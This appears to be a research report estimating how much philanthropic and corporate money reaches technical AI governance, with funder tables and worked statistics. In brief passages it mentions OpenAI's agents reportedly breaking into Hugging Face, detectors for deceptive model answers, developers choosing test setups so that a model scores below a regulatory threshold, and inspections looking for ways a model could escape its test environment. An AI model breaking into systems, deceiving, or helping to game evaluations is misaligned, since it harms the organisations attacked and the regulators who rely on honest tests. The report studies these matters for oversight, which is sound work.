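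CRAIG's first call opened on 1 April 2026 and gave faculty 26 days to apply. CRAIG planned to pick eight to ten finalists and let its industry members choose among them. If every finalist received a typical grant, the round would cost between $400,000 and $750,000. The call's topics included how to audit an AI system continuously from design to use, and whether the technical solutions that laws require are feasible. The feasibility question is almost exactly what Reuel and Bucknall's team means by technical AI governance, but the call also covered employee wellbeing, education and energy use.

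CRAIG's members both choose its projects and pay for them. They come from industries including insurance, health care, finance and frontier AI, and their interests differ. An insurer pricing the risk of someone else's AI system would benefit from a demanding audit, whereas a developer may prefer one that is easy to pass. CRAIG limits its research to questions that its members share, which could exclude work on the audits that developers would find most uncomfortable.

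### What can one year produce that five cannot?

The Future of Life Institute, which also helped fund the FlexHEG round, set up PhD fellowships on US-China AI governance. They cover five years of university fees and provide a stipend of $40,000 a year and a $10,000 research fund. Excluding fees, this comes to $210,000 per student. If fees were $30,000 a year, the total would be $360,000, or $72,000 a year, which is about the cost of one CRAIG project.

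Funding five one-year projects spreads the risk of failure and lets the funder choose new questions every year as the technology changes. However, CRAIG wants usable results at regular intervals within the first year, which favours applying a known method to a new case. In that time, a team could test an audit procedure on a member company's chatbot, but it would struggle to invent a cheat-resistant way to prove what data a model was trained on.

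Checking an arms-control agreement on AI requires people who understand both secure hardware and what the US and Chinese governments would accept. A PhD student with five years has time to learn both, and can abandon a failed idea in the second year without losing the grant. But the program is only adjacent to technical AI governance, because the fellowship's subject does not require engineering and a fellow could write a thesis entirely about diplomacy.

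A student who starts in autumn 2026 would finish in 2031. By then, a method for testing today's language models may be useless, but work on chips could still be useful because new security features take years to become standard.

A fellowship also cannot control what its graduates do next, and a $40,000 stipend does not narrow the gap between public and private pay after graduation. Larger training programs face the same problem. MATS, for example, prepares people for AI safety research in general, so its size does not show how many will work for regulators or on verification.

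Oxford's grant combines some advantages of both approaches. Students can work with experienced people on a shared problem, and the group can continue a project after a student leaves. OpenMined needed that kind of continuity to develop PySyft, which it began in 2017, tested with public stand-ins in 2024 and only later used on a company's private model.

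## Do science foundations and AI companies fund this work?

Science foundations and AI companies pay for some research that regulators could use, but they rarely name governance as the goal. Schmidt Sciences excluded "Policy and AI governance" from its 2026 call on trustworthy AI, although the call asked for better tests of AI systems, which inspectors need. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports research on emerging technologies, mentioned governance briefly in a call about computer security. The AI Safety Fund, Nvidia and OpenAI have mostly supported work on other subjects. By contrast, the Hewlett Foundation, a large American charity, made governance one of three areas in a new program.

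| Program | Who pays | Class | Sum | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science of Trustworthy AI, 2026 call | Schmidt Sciences | Adjacent | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to over $5 million, per project | None announced by late October 2026 |
| Multi-agent safety call | Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, ARIA and others | Partial | Up to $10 million | Applications closed in August 2026 |
| Emerging Technology and Security Initiative | Hewlett Foundation | Partial | $100 million over five years | $10 million in early grants |
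| Security technologies | Foresight Institute | Partial | $4.5–5.5 million a year, possibly shared with other subjects | Four examples published |
| AI Safety Fund | AI developers and philanthropies | Adjacent | Over $10 million | 11 in the latest cohort |
| Computing for UK research | Nvidia | Adjacent | $250 million of computing over five years | Pledged in October 2026 |
| Policy and pilot projects | OpenAI | Adjacent | $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits | 14 |

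### What would a regulator gain from Schmidt Sciences' call?

Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and his wife Wendy founded Schmidt Sciences in 2024. Its call closed on 17 May 2026 and had three aims:

- to explain why models learn goals that their developers did not intend, and to forecast when this will happen
- to develop measurements and training methods that still work in new situations
- to oversee AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, and groups of agents that interact

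The work on measurement would help a regulator most. Schmidt Sciences wanted tests with construct validity, meaning they measure what they are supposed to, and predictive validity, meaning the results match what happens in real use. A multiple-choice virology exam, for example, may show what a model knows but not whether it could guide a beginner through a laboratory procedure, in which case a rule based on the exam score would restrict the wrong models.

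Schmidt Sciences also asked what evidence would justify relying on a test, such as a detector for deceptive answers. Suppose a detector flags 90% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, then in 100,000 answers the detector will flag 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and 4,995 honest ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged answers will be deceptive. A regulator would need to know how common deception is before treating a flag as evidence against a developer.

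Another question was how to design tests that remain useful when a developer knows more than the evaluator. If a law required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 50% on a hacking test, a developer whose model scores 55% with good software tools and 45% without them would have a reason to test it without the tools. Better statistics would not solve this, because the score would be accurate for the setup the developer chose.

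The other two aims are mainly useful to developers. As an exception, under oversight, Schmidt Sciences asked how to trace an AI agent's actions to a verified person or organisation, which a court would need to do before holding anyone responsible. It excluded research on watermarking, filters that block harmful requests, and dangerous-capability tests that require a security clearance. Watermarking and dangerous-capability tests fall within Reuel and Bucknall's grid, so researchers doing that work needed other funders.

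Schmidt Sciences told applicants it was most interested in ambitious projects in the higher tier and preferred collaborations between several laboratories. It accepted applications from universities, national laboratories and non-profits worldwide, and capped indirect costs at 10%, as Georgetown's think tank CSET does. It also offered computing power, credits for commercial models and help from software engineers. Staff warned that proposals for new benchmarks would be uncompetitive without a credible argument that the results would be meaningful. This requirement is useful because regulators gain little from tests whose scores nobody can interpret.

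### What have the earlier awards paid for?

Schmidt Sciences planned to make decisions in summer 2026 but does not appear to have announced any awards by late October. By then it had announced 28 fellows in another AI program and $10 million for research on AI and the humanities. It may have already told the winners, but the earlier rounds are the only public evidence of what this program funds.

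Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced the first round, which funded 27 projects on testing and evaluating language models at an average of about $370,000 each. Later awards varied widely. TDAI's *Event Recap* (2026), from a data institute at Ohio State University, mentions one grant of $500,000 for AI safety research and another of $92,364 for work on safety while a model is answering. The largest grants in the 2026 call could exceed $5 million, more than ten times the first-round average.

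Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists the titles of 47 featured projects, including 20 about models that use extra computation on each answer. None of the titles mentions regulators, audits or chips. About seven of the other 27 address how much to trust a test, so they are the most useful to an inspector.

Two of those seven deal with contamination, in which test questions leak into a model's training data. Suppose a model can solve half the problems in a 100-question test but has memorised the answers to 20 questions chosen at random. It will get those 20 right and about 40 of the other 80, scoring about 60% instead of 50%. An inspector who detected the leak could discard the affected questions.

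Another project, "Five Nines of Reliability for AI Agents", is named after the engineering term for a system that works 99.999% of the time. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence by testing alone would require about 300,000 tasks without a failure. If the researchers find a cheaper way to support such a claim, regulators could demand higher reliability without making the tests unaffordable.

Counting grants by the recipient's job or department rather than by subject would also overstate the money for governance. For example, Aylin Caliskan co-directs the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, but her $300,000 Schmidt Sciences grant is for studying whether language models reason towards conclusions they already favour (Tech Policy Lab, *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award*, 2026).

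Schmidt Sciences says it funds basic safety research because companies have weak commercial reasons to do so, since the benefits are spread across society. The same argument applies to audit tools, perhaps more strongly, because a developer may lose money if an audit succeeds. Schmidt Sciences' exclusion of governance therefore seems to reflect a choice to specialise in science, and does not show that it considers governance tools less neglected.

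### A foundation that names governance

The Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced its Emerging Technology and Security Initiative in July. The initiative covers AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, and has three areas: protecting critical infrastructure, reducing security risks while safeguards are still feasible, and helping US states, allied governments and others develop rules for these technologies. It will fund universities, think tanks and other independent institutions, and some of the money will pay for policy work that involves no engineering.

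One Hewlett grant closely matches the field. UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* describes funding for Stephen Turner and colleagues at the University of Virginia to study how well AI benchmark scores track real abilities in a biology laboratory. Schmidt Sciences raised the same question of predictive validity. If high scores reveal little about laboratory ability, a regulator could not safely use them to decide which models need stronger safeguards. The grant is larger than CSET's four clearest governance awards combined, which could have totaled up to $3 million.

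### Checking what AI agents did

Schmidt Sciences' joint call with Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems, came closer to governance. Google.org also supported the call. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million in funding in June 2026, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* lists maximum grants of $300,000 in one tier and $1 million in the other.

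Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* called for research on large numbers of agents that work for different people. It covered realistic test environments, the science of agent networks, agent infrastructure, and oversight. The call counts as a partial technical AI governance program because the partners noted that features such as identity and accountability have governance implications, though they excluded purely policy-oriented work.

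Agents are harder to identify than people. If a marketplace bans a fraudulent agent, its owner can copy the agent and register the copies under new names. An identifier therefore has to lead back to the owner, and revoking it has to affect every copy. The partners asked for methods that would still work when agents are copied, modified or merged.

They also sought ways to prove which agent produced an output and to trace a failure through a chain of delegation. For example, a travel company's agent might hire a second agent to find hotels, which hires a third that steals customers' card details. An investigator would need a record of who delegated what and the limits each agent set for the next. The partners were willing to fund zero-knowledge proofs for cases where the record contains business secrets. Daniel Kang is adapting this method for audits with Open Philanthropy's money.

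The call overlaps heavily with ARIA's Scaling Trust program, whose aims helped inspire it. The partners chose to strengthen existing protocols instead of designing replacements because companies are already adopting the existing ones and may be reluctant to switch. This makes the results easier to use, but a regulator may inherit weaknesses from systems that companies designed for convenience.

### Foresight's cryptography grants

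The Foresight Institute offered grants for secure system design, automated searches for security flaws, and computing infrastructure that no single organisation controls. It also wanted to make cryptography more efficient, and listed AI auditing and governance among the uses. One technique it named is multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a result without showing each other their data.

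Suppose three AI developers had 4, 7 and 1 serious safety incidents last year, and a regulator needs only the total:

1. Each developer splits its number into three random parts that add up to it. The developer with 4 incidents might choose 10, −8 and 2.
2. It keeps one part and sends one to each of the others.
3. Each developer adds up the parts it now holds and publishes the sum.

If the other two split their numbers into −3, 9 and 1, and into 5, −6 and 2, the published sums are 12, −5 and 5. These add up to 12, the correct total, and nobody learns a competitor's figure unless two of the developers share what they know. The method cannot stop a developer from entering a false number, so a regulator would still need inspections or some proof that the inputs are true.

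Foresight was also interested in isolated computing environments with tamper-proof logs and hardware attestation, the technique that Imperial College's C3Infer project uses. Its published examples of past grants include a database of AI security incidents and an analysis of threats to watermarks and other protections, which both fit Reuel and Bucknall's grid. Another grant, for security training for companies, falls outside the grid.

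Most Foresight grants were between $10,000 and a little over $300,000, and individuals and companies could apply. Open Philanthropy preferred to leave small grants to other funders, so Foresight was a natural option for a cryptographer with an early idea. Foresight awards $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year, but it is unclear how much of this goes to security research. It warned applicants that it was changing the program's focus and would fund only a few exceptional projects in its third-quarter round.

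### Who runs the AI Safety Fund?

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, joined philanthropic partners in late 2023 to set up the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million. The partners included Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, who also paid for most of the FlexHEG round. One purpose of the fund was to enable independent, standardised evaluations of AI models, which is close to technical AI governance, although the fund does not use the term.

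After an initial cohort, the AI Safety Fund chose 11 recipients from over 100 proposals and gave them more than $5 million. Its calls for proposals covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. At least five of the 11 projects measure what AI could add to cyberattacks, biological threats or other large-scale harm. The recipients include the AI company Faculty AI, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, and the University of Illinois, where Open Philanthropy had also funded hacking tests.

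Morgan State University's project compares how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools, and Nemesys Insights is running a similar "human uplift" study. Such comparisons are more informative than testing a model alone, but they need many participants. If 8 of 40 people complete a task without AI and 14 of 40 complete it with AI, the success rate rises from 20% to 35%. The 95% confidence interval for that 15-point gain runs from about −4 to 34 points, so the result would be consistent with the AI making no difference. Regulators would need larger groups or repeated studies before basing a rule on it.

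The University of Toronto's project examines how sanctions might regulate groups of language-model agents. For example, agents that share a limited supply of computing time might refuse to trade with one that takes too much. The findings could help designers of agent marketplaces decide which penalties to build in, but a government could not use them to check a developer's conduct.

The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, managed the fund until it announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum now runs the fund itself and plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks. The latest cohort took about half of the original budget, and the earlier one also had to come out of it, so probably little is left unless the donors add more.

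### Nvidia's chips and OpenAI's grants

In October 2026 Nvidia pledged computing time worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Most of it is for the wider research community, and the rest will support Imperial College London and the BOLD and SOFAIR labs, which already share £60 million of public money. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* reports that the donation should help researchers strengthen safeguards for more powerful AI.

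Nvidia's pledge of computing time is about seven times the size of the Alignment Project's £27 million, but researchers cannot use it to pay salaries. At a rental price of $3 per chip per hour, the $50 million a year would keep about 1,900 chips running continuously, allowing much larger experiments on how agents behave than most universities can afford. The valuation is Nvidia's own, and the donation may cost the company less.

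The pledge would do little for the chip-verification projects that Longview Philanthropy wanted, because testing a tamper-resistant enclosure requires physical access to a chip and researchers will reach these chips through cloud providers. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in how governments restrict and monitor its products, so research on location checks or flaws in its GPUs will probably still need an independent funder.

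Both OpenAI, a company, and the OpenAI Foundation, a charity, make grants. In August 2026 the company chose 14 projects from more than 400 proposals, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research* (2026). The projects will share $1 million in cash, an average of about $71,000 each, for six months' work. Some will study AI safety and sharing information across borders, but others are about spreading the economic gains from AI. Researchers at Yonsei University will use AI to assess how well South Korea's legislature oversees the government, which is political science rather than research on governing AI.

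The OpenAI Foundation's AI Resilience program is for practical technical solutions to the risks of AI, which could include governance tools, but it is unclear how much of its money, if any, has gone to them. Two of the foundation's other recent commitments are unrelated to technical AI governance. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) describes $50 million for 163 American non-profits working on community services, the arts and journalism, and *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announces more than $125 million for scientific datasets. Anthropic's clearest contributions to outside research on AI safety are its shares of the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project, and neither share is public.

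### When developers pay for the tools that check them

A developer that pays for research on audits may benefit if the resulting tools are weak, slow or aimed at somebody else. The simplest way for it to influence the outcome is to choose what gets studied. None of the AI Safety Fund's 11 latest projects has a title about checking whether a developer has kept its promises or told the truth about its training. Most deal with misuse by outsiders or the behaviour of models, where developers and regulators largely want the same answers.

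But this does not prove that the companies steered the fund. Schmidt Sciences' featured projects have the same gap, and most of that program's money comes from a philanthropy. The joint call with Google DeepMind was closer to governance than Schmidt Sciences' own call, although it focused more on checking agents than on checking the companies that train them. Researchers may propose fewer projects on verifying companies' claims because they can rarely get the data they need.

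Funders have tried to limit developers' influence mainly by having someone else select grantees. For example, the UK's AISI chooses the Alignment Project's grantees, and the Meridian Institute used to be an intermediary between the AI Safety Fund and its corporate donors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, now runs the fund. It describes its selection only as "a rigorous review process" and does not name the reviewers or explain how it handles conflicts of interest.

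Foundations can also have conflicts of interest. OpenAI supplied model access for Schmidt Sciences' first round, and one of the recipients was Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, who sits on OpenAI's board. There is no evidence that this affected the awards, and excluding everyone with ties to AI companies would rule out many experts. Still, a regulator using Kolter's results would have reason to ask who reviewed his proposal and whether OpenAI could see the findings before publication.

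Researchers' dependence on AI companies for access may matter more than their dependence on them for money, because they can replace a lost grant, but only the developer can provide an unreleased model or its training records. In autumn 2026, OpenAI agreed to give four outside evaluators "deep access" to its systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, but does not say who will pay them. Apollo had also received a grant from the AI Safety Fund, which OpenAI helped to finance. OpenAI promises public reports from independent assessors, though Goodfire's work will mainly be for OpenAI's own researchers. Using several evaluators makes it harder for one friendly report to hide a problem, provided that each can publish without OpenAI's approval.

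Philanthropic grants are a partial alternative to funding from AI companies. Redwood Research is a non-profit that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in summer 2026. It runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. An evaluator with independent funding can walk away from a developer that tries to control its findings. However, Stan also reports that the next wave of this philanthropy depends on AI companies selling shares to the public. Donors who expect to give away AI shares would have a financial interest in the companies' success.

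No funder seems to have published evidence on whether its safeguards work. Medical researchers have studied the influence of company funding by comparing drug trials that manufacturers paid for with independent trials of the same drugs. A similar study of AI would need company-backed and independent teams to test the same model for the same risk, preferably with equal access. The AI Safety Fund's latest cohort has only 11 projects on different questions, too few and too varied for that comparison. Funders could start by publishing their conflict-of-interest rules, the reviewers' names and anonymous summaries of the proposals they rejected.

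## How much money is there, and how much reaches technical AI governance?

Philanthropic funders gave about $570 million to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. None of them appears to publish how much goes to technical AI governance. Grants since 2024 that fund only this work and have public amounts total about $11 million. Adding a share of broader grants raises the total to about $35 million, and including evaluations of AI models raises it to about $51 million.

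### What the largest funders give

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building up organisations). It was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone.

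Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compares 13 funders, including Manifund, a platform where people post projects and donors fund them in public. Manifund warns that many of its numbers are best guesses. The table uses the 1 November 2026 edition. "Staff" means Manifund's estimate of full-time staff working on AI safety, and the last row gives the totals.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Staff |
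|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Adviser to Good Ventures and other donors | $409M | $1,000M | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Charity with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | $60M | $200M | 18 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit | $30M | $100M | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | British and Swedish pooled fund | Not given | $100M | 12 |
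| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Organiser of grant rounds, mainly for Jaan Tallinn | $35M | $64M | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | Shared grant round that began in 2026 | $0 | $45M | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | $15M | $40M | 1 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science funder | $10M | $20M | 2 |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that also makes grants | $0 | $11M | 1 |
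| GTR AI Safety Fund | Fund of a German technology investor | Not given | $10M | 2 |
| Manifund | Funding platform | $6M | $8M | 2 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2M | $4M | 1 |
| **Total** | | **$566M** | **$1,852M** | **140** |

The 2026 column includes both results and guesses. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figure is one of the firmest, because by October the fund had published recommendations for 115 grants worth $63 million. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is much less certain because it is Manifund's estimate. In June the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for societal resilience to AI, but it had published no list by November. Macroscopic planned to give up to $100 million across all its focus areas, which include animal welfare, so its spending on AI will probably be lower. Longview has taken down the page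 that set its $200 million target.

Manifund's table leaves out governments, so it excludes the £27 million Alignment Project and ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI program.

### Why do the totals disagree?

Manifund's 2025 total for Coefficient Giving is $409 million, which is $58 million more than the funder's own figure of $351 million. Manifund added the grants listed on Coefficient Giving's website under the Navigating Transformative AI Fund ($324.3 million) and the Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR) Opportunities Fund ($85.0 million). The GCR fund may include work on dangers other than AI. Coefficient Giving's figure covers the three kinds of work the funder names, which may exclude policy grants, but it may include grants missing from the website. Neither figure contains the other, so the $58 million gap is not a measure of governance funding. The GCR fund's 2025 total on the website also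 fell by $12 million over two weeks in September 2026, apparently because staff had re-dated or reclassified some grants.

Two other figures of about $1 billion are easy to confuse with the one for 2026. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all the causes it supports, including malaria and farm animals. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, expected about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 from Good Ventures alone. Coefficient Giving, where he works, was also advising dozens of other AI safety funders, and he expected further grants from them.

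Longview Philanthropy reported a 2025 total of over $50 million in a review of the year. According to Manifund, a staff member later put the total at over $60 million, and an August 2026 job advertisement listed over $75 million. The highest figure covers all of Longview's causes, including nuclear weapons, so Manifund used $60 million.

Coefficient Giving reports the money it commits, which a grantee may take years to spend. For example, its latest grant to Epoch AI is worth $68 million over three years. If it all counts towards 2026, the total for that year includes about $45 million that Epoch will spend later. Coefficient Giving's post named four large AI grants, to Epoch, Redwood Research, a new alignment organisation called Resolution and a mathematicians' institute. They total at least $308 million, almost a third of what it expected to commit in the year.

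*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) gives the narrowest total, $220 million in "strict" AI safety funding for 2025. That figure is the starting point of a scenario model and is less than 40% of Manifund's total. In the model's base case, annual funding rises from $410 million in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, as the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders become able to sell their shares. Chuzeville estimates that the field could responsibly use only $920 million of the 2028 funding. Funders already expected to commit twice that amount in 2026, although their totals cover a wider range of work and include multi-year grants.

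### Counting the same dollar twice

Money often passes through more than one funder. In 2025 Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot Impact $25.6 million over three years, and in 2026 BlueDot began making its own grants on a large scale. A dollar that took this route could be counted in both Coefficient Giving's 2025 total and BlueDot's 2026 total. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $1.75 million through Manifund in 2025, about 30% of the money Manifund moved that year. The Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons before it closed.

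These overlaps barely affect the total. Even if all of BlueDot's 2026 grants, the Long-Term Future Fund's $2 million and the $2.8 million that the Tactical Opportunities Fund gave through Manifund in 2026 were counted twice, the error would be about $16 million, less than 1% of $1.85 billion. There may be larger overlaps that outsiders can't see. For example, if a donor takes advice from both Coefficient Giving and Longview, each could report the same gift. Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Good Ventures, also provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, but that money is counted twice only if Coefficient Giving includes it in its own total.

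Double counting distorts totals much more in a small field. The $4.1 million FlexHEG round included $2.7 million from Tallinn and $1 million from the Future of Life Institute. Adding those two gifts to the round's total would give $7.8 million, almost twice the real sum. Manifund's Trace database combines records from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Future of Life Institute and Tallinn's own list of donations, so anyone using it to study this round would need to check for duplicates.

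Adding up recipients' announcements can also count the same money more than once. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and CSET, the Georgetown think tank, among the safety non-profit's 2025 backers. Because CSET has also relied on funding from Coefficient Giving, some of the same money could appear in the records of Coefficient Giving, CSET and FAR.AI. It is safest to count each sum once, when it reaches the people who do the work.

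A recommended grant may also never be paid in full. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund introduced matching pledges, which a funder pays only if outside donors also give (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025).

### Does any funder report technical AI governance separately?

None of the 13 funders in Manifund's table appears to report its spending on technical AI governance separately. Coefficient Giving does report its spending on technical AI safety, which rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Its call for AI governance proposals listed technical AI governance as one of six areas, but the funder has not reported how much it spent on each.

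Outside analysts have used even broader categories. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) divides the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants into AI, biosecurity, other catastrophic risks and everything else. It estimates that $29.4 million, or 86% of the fund's giving for the year, went to AI. This is the average of $28.2 million for organisations that clearly worked mainly on AI and $30.6 million for all organisations that did some AI work. The estimate does not show how much went to governance.

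Trace, Manifund's funding database, allows finer searches. *Announcing Trace* reported $2.8 billion in AI safety funding at the database's launch in August 2026, and by November the figure was $3.5 billion. AI software assigned most of the cause labels, and Manifund warns that they may be wrong. Some of the totals are guesses because the funders do not report their grants. For example, Trace attributes $47 million to the Tactical Opportunities Fund since it began, but has individual records for only 9% of that. Searches by label cannot find a chip-security grant that is recorded only as part of a lump sum.

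### A floor of $11 million

There is no published figure, so the amount can only be estimated from individual grants. The lower bound counts only grants that are entirely for technical AI governance and whose amounts are public.

| Award | Sum | Section with details |
|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG round | $4.10M | "Who received the chip-verification money, and what came of it?" |
| Tallinn's separate FlexHEG grants | $0.80M | The same section |
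| Oxford Martin School, technical AI governance program | $5.42M | "What did Open Philanthropy's call for AI governance proposals ask for and fund?" |
| University of Illinois, proofs for AI audits | $0.62M | The same section |
| Oxford's Blavatnik School, protecting AI from theft | $0.26M | The same section |
| **Total** | **$11.20M** | |

The FlexHEG round is the only dedicated call with a public list of awards, so counting open calls alone would reduce the minimum total from $11.2 million to $4.1 million. Almost half of the $11.2 million is a single Oxford grant paid over four years.

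These awards date mostly from 2024 and 2025, so the fairest comparison is with all AI safety giving in those two years. Manifund's total for 2025 is $566 million. For 2024, Coefficient Giving reports $168 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $41 million. Longview gave at most about $30 million, because its 2025 figure was more than double, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave about $5.5 million. That makes about $245 million for 2024 and $811 million for both years:

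$11.2 million ÷ $811 million = 1.4%

The true share could be slightly smaller because several funders, including Macroscopic, have no public figure for 2024. Replacing Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving with Coefficient Giving's own would raise the share to 1.5%. Using Chuzeville's narrower definition changes the share more. The two awards in the table that clearly date from 2025, to the Oxford Martin School and Illinois, are about 1.1% of Manifund's total for that year but 2.7% of Chuzeville's.

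### An upper figure of $35 million

The upper figure adds grants that are only partly for technical AI governance, or whose sums are not public. It converts pounds at $1.33.

| Addition | Assumption | Sum | Section with details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI and the MIT project on AI trends | All of it, as ecosystem monitoring | $7.7M | "What did Open Philanthropy's call for AI governance proposals ask for and fund?" |
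| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | A quarter of the £18 million it moved into verification tools, because governance is one of four strands | $6.0M | "What have other public bodies funded?" |
| CSET's Foundational Research Grants | Six awards at the $750,000 limit | $4.5M | "What have universities and fellowships paid for?" |
| GovAI and RAND | A quarter of $12.8 million in flexible funding | $3.2M | "What did Open Philanthropy's call for AI governance proposals ask for and fund?" |
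| AISI's Systemic AI Safety Grants | Five projects at the £200,000 limit | $1.3M | "What have the UK AI Security Institute's grant schemes funded?" |
| Export-control research and a possible extra FlexHEG grant | All of it | $0.6M | "Who received the chip-verification money, and what came of it?" and the section on Open Philanthropy's call |
| Foresight Institute | Two grants of $300,000 | $0.6M | "Do science foundations and AI companies fund this work?" |
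| **Total additions** | | **$23.9M** | |

Adding this to the floor gives an upper figure of about $35 million. That includes about $7.3 million of British public money, which Manifund's totals exclude. Without that money, the upper figure is about 3.4% of AI safety giving in 2024 and 2025.

The assumptions about ARIA, GovAI and RAND are the weakest, because none of the three has published how it divided its money. If a quarter of ARIA's whole £59 million program went to governance, the upper figure would rise by another $13.6 million. But CSET and AISI probably gave some projects less than the maximum.

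The total could be higher than $35 million, because that figure leaves out any technical projects that Open Philanthropy funded through its governance call without publicly linking them to it, and anything Longview awarded for chip verification. Averaging the floor and the upper figure, as the analysis of the Survival and Flourishing Fund did, would give about $23 million, but there is no particular reason to think the total lies halfway, because the upper figure overstates some grants and omits others.

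### Money on offer

Announced budgets would make the field look much larger, but an offer is not an award. Three dedicated offers are not in the estimate:

- Longview's call for chip-verification projects offered $2 million to $10 million. Its review of 2025 mentions hardware among the emerging fields that its AI team helped to start, so it probably made some awards.
- The European Commission's tender for technical help with the AI Act was worth about €9 million, or $10.4 million at $1.15 to the euro.
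- The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between leading AI companies. Independent supervisors would oversee the inspections, which would look for security risks before a model's release, such as ways for it to escape a test environment.

Together these offers total between $17 million and $40 million. Much of the range comes from the inspection prize. Tallinn has promised at least $5 million and will add $1 for every $2 from other funders, up to $5 million more. If others gave $10 million, the prize would reach $20 million. The prize has no deadline, and the fund may never pay it if no company agrees to an inspection.

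The new GTR AI Safety Fund could also contribute. Its founder, Jan Beckers, committed €50 million over three to seven years. The fund's listed interests include international agreements and their verification, cybersecurity, and concentration of power, but it has not said how it will divide the money.

### What if model evaluations count?

Evaluations would add about $16 million for 2024 and 2025. Schmidt Sciences contributed the most, $10 million in its first round. Open Philanthropy's four grants for tests of AI agents and research on benchmarks add $3.4 million. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* mentions $358,850 for the Forecasting Research Institute to define and forecast "tripwire" evaluations, tests meant to show when a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. The AI Safety Fund's latest cohort includes at least five evaluation projects, worth about $2.3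 million if they received average grants.

Including all of this would raise the floor from $11.2 million to about $27 million, or 3.4% of AI safety giving, and the upper figure to about $51 million. Most of these grants do not clearly pass the intended-use test. But the $16 million leaves out evaluation work inside larger grants and Open Philanthropy's spending through its call on capability evaluations, for which it has not published a total. The Hewlett Foundation's $3.4 million for research on biology benchmarks would add more, but it is part of a program that Hewlett announced in 2026.

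For 2026, whether to count a single grant could matter more than all of these choices. Epoch AI's $68 million renewal is six times the floor, and Epoch's work fits the assessment and ecosystem monitoring rows of Reuel and Bucknall's grid. If the renewal is counted, funding for technical AI governance would appear to have grown several times over in a year. Without it, dedicated awards would have to reach about $26 million in 2026 to keep their 1.4% share of the $1.85 billion that funders expected to give.

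## Which gaps have funders named, and why do they persist?

Coefficient Giving has published the fullest lists of gaps. About half of the items fall under technical AI governance, such as software to secure AI development and technology to verify international agreements. It says these gaps persist because it receives very few good applications to fill them. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, which offers founders from $200,000 to more than $200 million to start or expand AI safety organisations.

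A shortage of applicants is probably only part of the problem, and the way funders design their calls may also matter. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave out slightly more than it had planned when it described the FlexHEG device in detail and agreed to pay companies. By contrast, Coefficient Giving's AI governance call described the work it wanted from engineers in one sentence and five examples.

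### What do funders say is missing?

Coefficient Giving listed gaps in two job advertisements, one in late 2025 for a recruiter to look for founders and one in May 2026 for grantmakers. It said there were many more gaps than it had listed. Because the lists were meant to attract applicants, the funder had a reason to make the gaps look large. The last column of the table covers whether a regulator, auditor or treaty partner would use the result.

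| Gap | Listed | Technical AI governance? |
|---|---|---|
| Software to run almost all frontier AI development and use in confidential computing environments | Late 2025 | Yes (security) |
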